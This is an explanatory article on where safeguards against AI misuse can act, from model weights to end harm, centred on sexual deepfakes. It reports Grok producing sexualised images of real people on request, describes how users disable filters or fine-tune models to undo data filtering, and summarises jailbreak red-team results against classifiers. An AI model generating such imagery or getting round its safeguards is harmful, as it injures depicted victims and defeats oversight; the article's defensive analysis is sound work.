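# Where to place AI safeguards: model weights, generation, storage, distribution or the end harm

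## From an AI model to a harm: the points where a safeguard can act

AI safeguards are technical, legal or organisational measures that aim to prevent or reduce harm done with artificial intelligence. They range from a developer's choice of training data to a court's award of damages. Most of these harms involve the same five steps, and a safeguard can act at any of them: a model exists as a set of weights, someone generates something with it, the output is stored, it is distributed to other people, and someone is hurt (the end harm). Points closer to the making of the model are called upstream, and points closer to the injured person are called downstream. Developers, platforms, regulators and researchers disagree about which point deserves the most effort, partly because the people who can act at each one have different information and different chances of undoing what has happened.

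A sexual deepfake of a real person passes through all five points. It is a realistic AI-made or AI-altered picture or video that shows an identifiable person nude or in a sexual situation. Without that person's consent, it counts as non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), a category that also includes real photographs. If the person is a child, it is child sexual abuse material (CSAM).

Much of the recent evidence comes from one episode. In late December 2025, users of the social network X discovered that Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, would undress people in photographs on request. The New York Times (2026) conservatively estimated that about 1.8 million of the images Grok posted on X were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated just over three million sexualised images of women, men and children. According to the table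 in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, an AI-assisted analysis classed 12,995 images in a sample of 20,000 as sexualised, and the group reached its estimate by applying that share to the 4.6 million images Grok had made in about nine days.

### Open-weight and hosted models

An AI model consists of weights, the numbers it learned in training, and anyone with a copy of them can run or alter the model. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. A hosted model stays on its provider's computers, and users send it requests over the internet, which the provider can read, filter or refuse.

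Two image generators from 2022 show what can follow from the choice between hosting a model and releasing its weights. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compares OpenAI's DALL-E 2, a hosted model, with Stable Diffusion, which Stability AI released with open weights a few months later. OpenAI filtered explicit images out of the training data, screened requests and results, and suspended suspicious accounts. Researchers later got DALL-E 2 to produce some explicit images, but Kamachee and colleagues knew of no evidence that anyone had used it at scale to make sexual images of particular people. Stable Diffusion came with a licence and a filter for explicit content, but nobody could enforce the licence, and users could disable the filter on their own copies. Versions derived from the model became effective tools for making non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII).

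The comparison is imperfect because the two products differed in more than how they were released. Stability AI had also trained its model on loosely curated web data that contained pornography and some CSAM. Hosting a model, as Grok's provider does, makes it possible to refuse requests, but the provider must also be willing to do so. The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot's generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026) summarises lawsuits in which Oregon and Virginia allege that Musk's companies deliberately kept safeguards weak to win users.

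### A sexual deepfake at each of the five points

*X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes a lawsuit by three teenagers in Tennessee. Abusers had taken one plaintiff's yearbook and homecoming photographs, generated illegal sexual material from them and spread it online. This section follows a case like that one, starting with the model weights.

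Safeguards on the model weights can come from the developer, the websites that offer models for download, and any government with power over them. None of them sees what a particular user does with the model. A developer sees training data and test results. It can remove sexual images from the data, so that the model becomes bad at producing them, or keep the weights to itself. A download site sees a little more, because people who upload altered versions of a model tend to label them. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found almost 35,000 downloadable variants built to depict identifiable people, most of them on the site Civitai, with close to 15 million downloads in total. Of the roughly 2,000 variants it examined in detail, 96% targeted women.

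An open release cannot be undone even if severe harm follows, according to Anderljung and Hazell in *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, a summary of their research for policymakers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise describes the risks as spreading "irreversibly" from the moment of release. Releasing a better version does not stop people from using the earlier one. Stability AI removed explicit material from the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0, yet Hawkins and colleagues still counted more than 3 million monthly downloads of version 1.5 on a single site. Download sites can delete their own copies, but users can upload the models elsewhere. After Civitai banned models of real people in 2025, users re-uploaded more than 5,000 of them to another site, according to reporting by the news outlet 404 Media cited in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*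 by Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026). This is called displacement: harmful activity moves to another tool or place after a safeguard blocks the old one. The provider of a hosted model, by contrast, can change or withdraw it for every user at once.

Hosted and open-weight models differ most at generation. The provider of a hosted model has the yearbook photograph, the request and the finished picture, all tied to an account, and can refuse before the picture reaches the user. It seldom knows whether the person in the photograph agreed, because that tends to emerge only at later stages. If the abuser runs an open-weight model on a home computer, no provider receives anything, and only the abuser can stop the generation.

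Between those extremes are nudifier apps, which put a simple interface in front of an image model, and the app stores that carry them. Ding and colleagues cite a 2026 count of 55 such apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's; both companies removed dozens after press coverage. Restricting one interface can still leave the model available through others. X limited the Grok chatbot to paying subscribers on 9 January 2026, but journalists found that other people could still reach the same image function through the company's other products. Regulators' powers are also limited. Ofcom (2026), the British communications regulator, could investigate the sharing of these pictures on X but concluded that it had no power to investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service. A provider can close an abuser's account afterwards but cannot delete pictures the abuser has already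 saved.

Unless the picture stays on a private device, it is next stored on a company's servers, and the company can delete it. To find it, the company can use hash-matching, which compares each file's short digital fingerprint with a list of fingerprints of known illegal files. This method misses newly made pictures because their fingerprints are not on the list. Deleting a file removes only that copy, and somebody has to order the deletion. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports on a Wired investigation that found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician publicly viewable on Grok's website in June 2026, five months after xAI announced limits on image generation.

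Infrastructure providers know less about individual files but have more power over whole sites. Mr.Deepfakes, a sexual deepfake site with more than 650,000 users, closed in May 2025 after an unnamed service provider cut it off permanently and the operators lost their data. A few companies hold much of this power. In an audit that Ding and colleagues cite, Amazon and Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 of 85 nudifier websites.

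Different companies usually handle generation and distribution, but in the Grok episode the chatbot posted its pictures directly into public replies on X, so one corporate group controlled the model, the servers and the audience. A platform can see the post, the account behind it, how widely it has spread and any complaints, sometimes from the person in the picture. It can remove the post, but it cannot undo the views or recall the copies. Removal may also be incomplete. The Record reports that almost 30% of the images of children found by the Center for Countering Digital Hate were still on X a week or more after somebody had flagged them, and that many remained reachable at separate addresses after removal. Outside pressure comes even later. Ofcom opened its formal case on 12 January 2026, and the October update to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) still listed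 the case as open.

By the time the harm reaches the teenager, those who can act are the victim, the family, the school, the police, the courts and support services. Unlike anyone earlier in the chain, they can see who has suffered and often who did it, but they have the least power to reverse the harm. Ding and colleagues list psychological, physical, financial and reputational injury, and a tendency among women and girls to withdraw from online life. A court can punish the abuser and award money, and counselling can help.

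The steps do not always happen in order. An abuser who threatens to publish a picture does harm before distributing it, even if they never do. Some schools in Australia and South Korea now let pupils take their photographs out of the yearbook. That may protect them, but it means potential victims give up being pictured with their classmates.

### Activity and outcome measures

Companies and agencies mostly record activity measures, which count their own work, such as the number of requests refused, reports filed or posts deleted. An outcome measure tracks the harm itself, such as how many teenagers had a sexual deepfake made of them in a given year.

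The difference matters because an activity measure can rise for opposite reasons. Kamachee and colleagues note that reports involving generative AI to the tip line of the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024. That rise could reflect more abuse or more diligent reporting of the same amount of abuse. The total also includes material other than images, such as guides to grooming. Similarly, X's first quarterly report to Ofcom on hate and terror content showed faster review of user complaints, but the regulator still had concerns about how effective the takedowns were, according to Telecompaper's *Ofcom updates on X content monitoring and Grok investigation*.

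Civitai said that it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models optimised for CSAM and was removing five to ten such models a month. Hawkins and colleagues take this as a sign that determined enforcement can work, but those figures alone measure only the site's enforcement activity. Their own search, which found no model on the site designed to produce photorealistic pictures of minors, is better evidence. Even so, it applies to only one website, and the people behind the 400 attempts may have gone to another.

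Surveys measure the harm more directly. Hawkins and colleagues cite one in which 15% of American high school students had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone connected with their school, and another in which 13% of British teenagers had experienced a sexually explicit deepfake. These figures do not depend on any platform's logs. Asking the same questions before and after a policy change could show whether a safeguard worked, which a single survey cannot do, provided nothing else changed at the same time. There may be little alternative for open-weight models, because one download can produce any number of images and nobody counts them.

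### The Misuse Chain

*Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) sorts safeguards by a coarser scheme, the Misuse Chain, which has three stages: someone gains the capabilities needed for a misuse, the misuse causes harm, and society responds. Controls on weights and generation belong to the first stage. Measures against storage and distribution belong to the second, where they limit the harm. Safeguards at the end harm fall partly in the second stage and partly in the third, which includes punishment to deter future abusers and some remedy for victims.

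Their scheme shows more clearly than a list of five points that the capabilities needed to cause harm include more than AI. A maker of toxins needs chemicals, a propagandist needs accounts that look authentic, and the abuser in the yearbook case needs a photograph and somewhere to send the result. The scheme also shows that an upstream measure can be useful without blocking anything. If a provider marks its pictures invisibly or keeps a record of who made them, platforms are more likely to recognise the pictures later and the police are more likely to find the maker, while ordinary users lose almost nothing.

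Blocking is a different matter, since nearly every measure that stops misuse also stops some legitimate use. Anderljung and Hazell call this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff and propose a formula for it:

Misuse-Use Tradeoff = Value Ratio × Targetedness Ratio

Value Ratio = (number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm per misuse ÷ average value per use)

Targetedness Ratio = (true-positive rate ÷ false-positive rate) × (average effect on misuses ÷ average effect on uses)

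The Value Ratio describes the model before anyone intervenes. A ratio of 1 means that the harm of all misuses equals the value of all uses. The Targetedness Ratio describes the safeguard. The true-positive rate is the share of misuses the safeguard catches, the false-positive rate is the share of legitimate uses it catches by mistake, and the last fraction accounts for the fact that catching something may not stop it completely. Multiplying the two ratios gives the harm prevented for each unit of legitimate value lost, so a result above 1 means that the safeguard does more good than damage. At one point the paper's prose inverts the definition of targetedness, giving it as the loss of use divided by the reduction in harm. The formula is the better version because it fits the paper's statement elsewhere that a high Targetedness Ratio is desirable.

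### A worked example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that people use an image model legitimately 1,000,000 times a year, each use worth 1 unit, and misuse it 1,000 times, each misuse doing 200 units of harm. There are 0.001 misuses per legitimate use, so the Value Ratio is 0.001 × 200, or 0.2, and the model does five times as much good as harm.

A filter on requests catches 80% of misuses and 1% of legitimate uses. If it completely stops whatever it catches, its Targetedness Ratio is 80 and its score is 0.2 × 80 = 16. Withholding the model stops 90% of both, assuming that a tenth of misusers and a tenth of legitimate users find a substitute. Its Targetedness Ratio is therefore 1 and its score is 0.2.

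The filter scores high despite making many mistakes. It refuses 1% of a million legitimate requests, or 10,000, and stops 800 misuses, so it makes more than twelve errors for every success. Anderljung and Hazell think real filters on image requests will also mostly produce many more false positives than true positives. The filter scores well here only because each misuse does 200 times as much harm as a legitimate use does good. Displacement would lower the score. If half of the blocked abusers turned to an open-weight model, the average effect on misuses would fall to one half and the score to 8.

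Now raise the harm of each misuse from 200 to 10,000 and leave everything else alone.

| Harm per misuse | Measure | Harm averted | Use lost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | Filter | 160,000 | 10,000 | 16 |
| 200 | Withholding the model | 180,000 | 900,000 | 0.2 |
| 200 | Extra step from filter to withholding | 20,000 | 890,000 | 0.02 |
| 10,000 | Filter | 8,000,000 | 10,000 | 800 |
| 10,000 | Withholding the model | 9,000,000 | 900,000 | 10 |
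| 10,000 | Extra step from filter to withholding | 1,000,000 | 890,000 | 1.12 |

Withholding the model is the better choice here, although the filter still has by far the better ratio, 800 against 10. Going beyond the filter to withhold the model prevents another 1,000,000 units of harm and blocks another 890,000 units of use, for a net gain of 110,000. The ratio measures how precisely a safeguard targets misuse, not how much harm it prevents, so a safeguard that caught a single misuse and blocked no legitimate use would have an infinite ratio. A stricter measure should be judged by comparing the further harm it would prevent with the further use it would block.

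Severe enough harm can justify an earlier, blunter control even when a more precise one is available. In this example, withholding the model becomes the better choice above 8,900 units of harm per misuse, because preventing 100 more misuses then outweighs the 890,000 units of lost use. The result depends on how good the filter is. If it caught 85% of misuses with the same loss of use, withholding the model would prevent only 50 more, worth 500,000 units, which would not make up for the lost use. Anderljung and Hazell reach a compatible position without this calculation. They generally prefer later measures, and find restrictions on capabilities most warranted where the harm is especially large, where measures at other stages work poorly, or where there is a way to restrict access that spares ordinary users.

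Nobody has good values for these terms for sexual deepfakes, and Anderljung and Hazell list empirical estimates of the tradeoff among the research still to do. For some products, the answer does not depend on these values. They give the example of DeepNude, an app whose only function was to remove the clothes from pictures of people. Because the app had almost no legitimate use, even the least selective control would block very little of value. A general-purpose image model can make the same picture, but it has millions of other users, so the size of each term matters.

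## The case for control over model weights

People who would put most of the effort into controlling the weights argue that an open release is permanent. The developer cannot recall the copies or stop users from removing the safeguards, so the release decision is the last chance to prevent any harm that nobody can stop later.

Anderljung and Hazell accept this argument for harms that have no good later defence. They compare such cases with nuclear weapons, which are so hard to defend against that states try to stop them from spreading. Chemical weapons pose a similar problem, because an attacker has many possible targets and punishing the attacker afterwards doesn't protect the victims. In 2021, two researchers used a drug-discovery model to look for poisons, and within a few hours it had generated more than 40,000 toxic molecules on a 2015 laptop. Anderljung and Hazell would offer models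 like this only through an online interface that blocks highly toxic results, with an approval process for researchers who need them to develop countermeasures.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) applies the argument to national security. It calls a technology offence-dominant if wide access helps attackers more than defenders, and it puts AI-assisted bioweapons and attacks on infrastructure in that class. A pathogen keeps copying itself while scientists work on a treatment. Power and water systems may run unpatched software for years because operators cannot interrupt the service or the software's maker has gone out of business. The paper supports letting defence-dominant technology spread widely, and it acknowledges that frequently updated software such as the Chrome browser is easier to protect. But it proposes an international ban on releasing the weights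 of models as capable as an expert virologist.

The case for control over model weights rests more on how bad an attack could be than on a record of past ones. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) describes verifiable examples of harm from modified models as "surprisingly scarce", perhaps because it is hard to prove that a modification caused a particular injury. Its most concrete example is the more realistic deepfakes that people have made with altered versions of Stable Diffusion. Platforms and courts can still act against a deepfake after someone has made it, so for images the argument depends more on the fact that a release is permanent than on a lack of time to respond.

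### Withholding and guarding the weights

The simplest control is for the developer to keep the weights private and host the model, which Anderljung and Hazell call structured access. The developer can test the model for dangerous abilities and check who the users are before letting anyone use it.

Developers cannot foresee every misuse through testing, which is a reason to release a model in stages. A developer publishes a small version first, watches what people do with it and then decides whether to release the next one. OpenAI did this with its language model GPT-2, publishing four sizes between February and November 2019. It could not recall any version once it was published, so staging only gave it time to learn before the next release. Staging also depended on nobody else releasing a comparable model first. In August, two graduate students at Brown University published a replication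 of the largest version, more than two months before OpenAI released the original.

Withholding a model's weights achieves little if someone steals them, since a thief gets the same unrestricted copy as a downloader. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, defines five security levels by the attackers each should stop. Level 1 should stop amateurs, and level 2 should stop professionals looking for easy targets. Level 3 should stop criminal syndicates and insiders. Level 4 should stop the routine operations of leading state hacking agencies, and level 5 should stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

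Hendrycks and his co-authors want security that holds against well-resourced terrorists and ideologically motivated employees, which is roughly level 3. They would give access to the weights only to staff who need it, vet employees more thoroughly and have governments share intelligence about hackers' tactics. They consider security against a superpower implausible because it could take years and would push out the Chinese nationals who make up a double-digit percentage of researchers at most American AI companies. A rival state might therefore still obtain the weights. They accept that risk because they think terrorists are far more likely than states to build a bioweapon, and that a public release could therefore be the greater threat.

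### Removing dangerous material from the training data

A developer who intends to publish the weights can first try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. Language models acquire most of their knowledge in pretraining, when they learn to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous collection of text. If that collection leaves out text on a dangerous subject, the model has less knowledge of the subject for anyone to extract later.

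O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this with knowledge related to biological threats, using harmless facts as a stand-in for dangerous ones. They compiled a list of keywords from 24,453 documents on the subject and searched the training data for texts containing at least two of them. In the main part of training they discarded every text this search flagged, about 8.4% of documents. For a shorter final phase they compared this rule with a less strict one, which used a classifier to pick out the harmless documents among those flagged and keep them. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing as training.

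They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (weights) from scratch on 550 billion tokens, some with the filter and some without. On one type of test about the removed subject, the filtered models scored no better than chance. On a multiple-choice test, they scored better than chance but worse than the unfiltered model. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not drop.

The harder test was fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of texts. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing subject for up to 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models whose safeguards were added after pretraining. Earlier safeguards of that kind had typically failed within several hundred steps. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles, which a business might do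 for ordinary reasons, quickly undid a rival safeguard but left the filter's effect intact.

The filter failed when the model was given the missing information during use. O'Brien and colleagues prepared 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and a filtered model answered them well when it also received the abstract. A model with a search tool could therefore retrieve what the filter had removed. Circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous text, did block these answers, but no combination of safeguards withstood fine-tuning and supplied information together. The researchers point out that someone who can search for a document could also read it without the model. That is reassuring about simple facts, but less so about material that a novice would need help to understand.

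O'Brien and colleagues also doubt that filtering works for every kind of bad behaviour. Other researchers who filtered out toxic text sometimes got models that were easier to manipulate. O'Brien's team suspects that a filter can remove precise scientific facts because they come from a small number of documents, whereas a tendency to be abusive or to comply with harmful requests can emerge without any particular document.

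### How much it costs to undo a filter

Ten thousand steps is far more than earlier safeguards withstood, but O'Brien and colleagues concede that it is not much in absolute terms. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that a fine-tuning run like theirs costs about $50 in rented computing power, and that reversing the filter would cost less than $100. That assumes the attacker already has suitable text. The research dataset and tests that O'Brien and colleagues used cost more than $200,000 to make, so collecting the data may be a bigger obstacle than paying for the computing power.

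Obtaining data is less of an obstacle for biology models that learn from protein sequences, because most of the relevant sequences are public. Maiwald and colleagues trained such models, with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, after removing proteins from viruses. The filtered models became worse at predicting viral proteins and stayed about as good at predicting others. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored the lost performance for less than $80, even in the largest model. The researchers trained each model only once, and they measured predictions about proteins, not anyone's ability to cause an outbreak.

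Finer filtering of training data removes more of the targeted knowledge for the same loss of other knowledge. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual medical words and phrases instead of whole documents, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. With document filtering, the fraction was about one-thirtieth.

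The factor of 7,000 describes how little medicine the model had learned, not how hard it would be to teach it medicine afterwards. Teaching it took 13 times as much fine-tuning as teaching a model that had gone through unlearning, which tries to erase knowledge after pretraining. Even this smaller advantage may not be typical. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) ran a similar comparison on models with about 1 billion parameters and found that models trained with token filtering needed only about 1.5 times as much fine-tuning as those that had gone through unlearning.

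### Training a model to resist modification

Researchers call a model tamper-resistant if its safeguards survive deliberate attempts to remove them. They usually try to add this resistance after pretraining, for example with unlearning or circuit breaking. These defences largely failed the tests in *TamperBench* (2026), a toolkit that covers 21 open-weight language models and nine kinds of tampering. Williams and colleagues add that well-meaning users can weaken a model's safety training by accident when they fine-tune it on ordinary data.

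Glarou and Jaggi build the resistance into pretraining. They train a model on filtered text, but after every 50 steps they take one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed medical documents, making the model worse at predicting them. An attacker then needed 2.09 million tokens of medical papers to bring their largest model level with an unfiltered one, about 20 times the 0.10 million needed after filtering alone. In their smallest model, the increase was about threefold.

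The method is promising because its gain increased with model size, but 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the roughly 20 billion used in the original training. It is also unclear whether larger models are generally harder to tamper with. Undoing the protein filter took more computing as the models grew, but in Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, undoing an ordinary filter took slightly fewer tokens in the largest model than in the smallest. All of these models are far smaller than the leading ones, so neither trend is a safe guide to how those would respond to tampering.

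For now, filtering and tamper resistance make misuse harder but don't prevent it. They may stop a casual user who lacks the data or skill to fine-tune a model. But they offer little protection against the organised terrorist group described in the strongest arguments for controlling weights, because such a group could easily afford $100.

### Image models and the sites that host them

Developers who try to prevent image models from producing CSAM face an additional legal problem, because they cannot freely collect the illegal images or test a model by asking it to produce them.

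Stable Diffusion learned from parts of LAION-5B, a public dataset of links to more than five billion captioned images. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported finding more than 3,200 suspected CSAM images in it, and outside organisations confirmed about 1,000 of them. LAION, the German non-profit that compiled the dataset, withdrew it and published a new version in August 2024 with 2,236 links removed. Removing the links could not change models that people had already trained on the old version and downloaded.

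Clean training data is not enough either, because users can fine-tune a model to put back what the developer left out. They usually do this with an adapter, a file of a few megabytes that adjusts an image model to a particular person, style or subject. A hosting site can delete a harmful adapter only after finding it, and Civitai relies on users and outsiders to report them, according to *Evaluation without Generation* (Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues, 2026).

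Descriptions of adapters are of limited help in identifying the ones that can generate CSAM. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (Africa, Heine and colleagues, 2026) examined 63,288 adapters on a large hosting site and found detailed training records for only 21% of them. Uploaders write the descriptions and can lie. A moderator could normally test an adapter by generating a few pictures, but generating CSAM is illegal in the United States whatever the reason.

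Suriyakumar and colleagues, from MIT, Boston University and the child-safety non-profit Thorn, developed a way to audit an adapter without producing any images. They attach the adapter to the image model it was made for and feed in random noise, the normal starting point for generating an image, without a text prompt. They record the activity in some of the model's internal layers as it processes the noise, then average over many noise samples to get a numerical profile of the adapter. A classifier compares this profile with those of adapters whose purpose is known.

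Suriyakumar and colleagues tested the method on real CSAM adapters, which they accessed through authorised organisations. There were 18 for one image model, 34 for another and 74 for a third, and the classifier caught them all. But the samples are small, so even if they were typical of what offenders make, the true miss rate could be as high as about 15% for the model with 18 adapters and about 4% for the one with 74. The researchers caution against reading the results as near-perfect detection in practice.

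False alarms could be a bigger problem. For one of the three models, the classifier wrongly flagged 4.2% of adapters trained on non-sexual images. At that rate, 100,000 harmless uploads would produce about 4,200 false alarms, and moderators could not lawfully check them by generating a picture. The press release, WebWire's *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content*, gives the method's accuracy as 100%, but that figure applies only to the CSAM adapters. However, the method kept working after the researchers made superficial changes to the files, while a simpler method that read the raw weights became less reliable.

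Africa and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, analyze adapters without running the model at all. They extract a compact fingerprint from each adapter's weights and train a classifier on harmless examples. It distinguished adapters trained on the faces of children, youths and adults with a score of 0.993, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. However, they did not test it on CSAM adapters. Most adapters that depict children are presumably harmless, so a site would need some further sign of sexual content before removing one.

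Either method would let a site screen adapters before publishing them, which is better than waiting for complaints. The studies measure only detection, so they don't show whether offenders would stop or exchange the files in private.

### Knowledge that defenders need

One objection to filtering is that it takes knowledge away from everybody, including people working to prevent harm. Rathi and Radford filtered out medicine, and their largest filtered models scored close to chance on medical exam questions. That was a success for the experiment, but it would make the models useless in a clinic. The models also lost a little of their biology. In the protein experiments, Maiwald and colleagues measured how much better larger models were than smaller ones at predicting the effects of mutations. With the filter, this improvement was only 36% of normal for viral proteins but 99% for other proteins.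 Vaccine designers can use predictions about viral proteins.

More precise methods do less damage to a model's knowledge of neighbouring subjects. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a method that confines knowledge of a subject to a designated part of the network. It removed biology from a model trained on Wikipedia with less loss of other knowledge than filtering caused. But even a precise method doesn't help defenders who need knowledge of the dangerous subject itself.

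A provider could instead give different people different models. O'Brien and colleagues suggest filtering a model and then letting trusted users connect it to a database of the missing knowledge. They found that a filtered model can still use this knowledge when it is supplied, which is a weakness of filtering but becomes useful if the provider controls the database.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) describes a way to keep knowledge of each sensitive subject in a small, removable module added to the main network. A text on virology always trains the virology module and only sometimes the main network, while ordinary text always trains the main network. The provider can later switch the virology module on for an approved laboratory and off for everyone else. In models with up to 5 billion parameters, switching a module off worked about as well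 as filtering the training data, and a single training run could replace the five needed for separate models. To test whether an attacker could restore a missing subject, the researchers used only about half a million tokens, and they expect that someone with more data could recover part of it.

Both proposals answer the objection for hosted models. With an open release, the developer could publish the main network and withhold the modules, but then defenders would have to apply for access and might not get it. Anderljung and Hazell warn that restricting academics' access to the most advanced models could also make it harder for society to understand and scrutinise those models.

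### When an equivalent model is freely available

A control on one developer may achieve nothing if people can get an equally capable model from another. The drug-discovery model that produced the list of toxins was built with publicly available data and software, so keeping its weights secret would not have stopped a competent chemist from building a similar one. Open-weight language models also tend to catch up with the best closed ones within about a year.

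Anderljung and Hazell reply that restrictions are still worthwhile if they reduce the number of people who can cause harm, even if some train their own model. Whether that is enough depends on who switches to another model. In the earlier invented example, where each misuse does 10,000 units of harm, withholding the model prevents 1,000,000 more units of harm than filtering requests does, but blocks 890,000 more units of legitimate use. If a free equivalent appears and half of the blocked misusers and half of the blocked legitimate users move to it, both figures halve and withholding remains slightly better. If 80% of the misusers move but only half of the legitimate users do, withholding prevents just 200,000 more units of harm and blocks 445,000 more units of legitimate use. The restriction then does more harm than good, because it mainly affects people who were not determined enough to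 go elsewhere.

The objection is therefore strongest against a company acting alone, so supporters of control over weights mostly seek rules that cover many developers. Williams and colleagues expect governments will have to make the original developers reduce the risks from later modifications, for instance by restricting which changes users can make. They think rules for the people who modify models may also be necessary in some cases, but these people are numerous and varied, and broad rules could stifle useful work. The ban that Hendrycks and his co-authors propose would be international, because they think rival states share an interest in keeping such models from terrorists. It would have to take effect before anyone releases such a model, since no agreement could retrieve the copies afterwards.

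## The case for control when content is generated

People who run hosted models argue for stopping harm when content is generated. The provider sees both the request and the answer, so it can block a harmful output before anyone can save or share it. It can also correct its mistakes after release.

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out a version of this view for Google DeepMind in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. They would first test whether a model has abilities that could cause severe harm, and add protections only if it does. They would train the model to refuse harmful requests, monitor the service for people trying to use the dangerous abilities, and restrict those abilities to vetted users. They would also guard the weights against theft. A red team, testers who play the attacker, would then try to get past the protections. The testers would get advantages, such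 as full knowledge of the defences, because a real attacker might try much harder than the testers.

Shah and colleagues concede that these tests show how hard it is to reach a dangerous ability, and that more research is needed to relate that difficulty to overall risk. Most of the evidence for control at generation has the same limitation.

### The path of one request

Suppose the abuser in the yearbook case uploads the photograph to a hosted model and asks for a sexual picture. Providers arrange their checks differently, but OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) describes most of the common ones.

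The provider can begin with the account. OpenAI bans people who break its rules on child abuse, and its investigators look for those who return under a new account. It then checks uploads using hash-matching and a classifier, built by Thorn, that looks for abuse images nobody has catalogued yet. The yearbook photograph would pass both checks because nothing in it is illegal. The written request reveals the abuser's intent, and an input classifier that reads the text can block it.

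If the request gets through, the model may still refuse. Developers train models to do this after pretraining, but users can sometimes get around it with an unusual prompt, known as a jailbreak. An output classifier also checks the answer, and can check text as the model writes it and cut it off partway. Checking the output helps when a jailbreak has disguised the request but the answer is recognisably harmful. A provider that lets the output through may also add a watermark.

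Some misuse becomes visible only across many requests, so providers also monitor accounts over time. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). These included hacking, influence campaigns, fraud and biological misuse. At OpenAI, human experts review possible child abuse only after a classifier has flagged it.

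The last step is to suspend the account and tell the authorities. OpenAI reports all the child sexual abuse material it finds to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, including requests for it as well as uploads. A blocked attempt can therefore still lead the police to an abuser. The number of reports measures activity, though, and OpenAI notes in its figures for the first half of 2025 that it may file several reports about one user or one piece of content.

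Enforcement is harder when people use the model through another company's app. OpenAI tells the app's developer about the offending user and gives the developer a chance to ban that person. If the problem persists, OpenAI bans the developer.

### How well classifiers resist attack

Anthropic has published the most detailed test results for this kind of safeguard. It trains its Constitutional Classifiers on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a set of written rules about what the model may and may not help with. The rules allow help with college chemistry homework, for example, but not with the synthesis of chemical weapons.

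Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first version of the classifiers, in 2025, cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, stopping 95% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. The classifiers also refused an extra 0.38% of harmless requests and added 23.7% to the cost of computing. If a blocked attack yields nothing, those figures give a Targetedness Ratio of 250, about three times that of the hypothetical filter in the earlier example. Anthropic also offered rewards to anyone who could break the system, and participants found one universal jailbreak, a strategy that works on many questions.

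*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that reads each request and answer together. The old system checked them separately, and attackers had learned to make each look innocent by itself. To save money, the new system works in two stages. A probe, a simple formula applied to the numbers the model has already computed while answering, screens every exchange. Only exchanges that look suspicious go to a larger classifier, which makes the final judgment together with a probe. The first stage can flag exchanges readily because a false alarm there leads to a second check rather than a refusal.

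The red team had to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Other language models graded the answers against a checklist. An answer counted as harmful if it met at least half as many criteria as the answer from a model without safeguards. An attack that got harmful answers to more than five of the eight questions counted as a high-risk vulnerability. Cunningham and colleagues tested the earlier design and three versions of the new one.

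| System | Red-team attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design, separate checks | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 |
| Request and answer read together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 |
| The same, in two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 |
| Final system, with probes | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 |

The final system looks almost four times as robust as the earlier design, but one vulnerability is weak evidence. At the earlier design's rate, testers would have expected to find three or four in 198,000 attempts. If the attempts were independent, they would have had about a 12% chance of finding one or none by luck. The rewards and the questions also changed between tests.

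The improvement in cost and false alarms is much clearer. The final system adds about 1% to computing costs, and it flagged 0.05% of requests over a month of real traffic.

Whether anyone has found a universal jailbreak for the final system depends on the definition. Anthropic reports that nobody has, and no attack got answers to all eight questions in detail comparable to an unguarded model's. But elsewhere the paper defines a universal jailbreak as one that works on most of the questions in a subject, and the one high-risk vulnerability worked on at least six of the eight. Experts outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version without probes, using substantial effort and automated tools.

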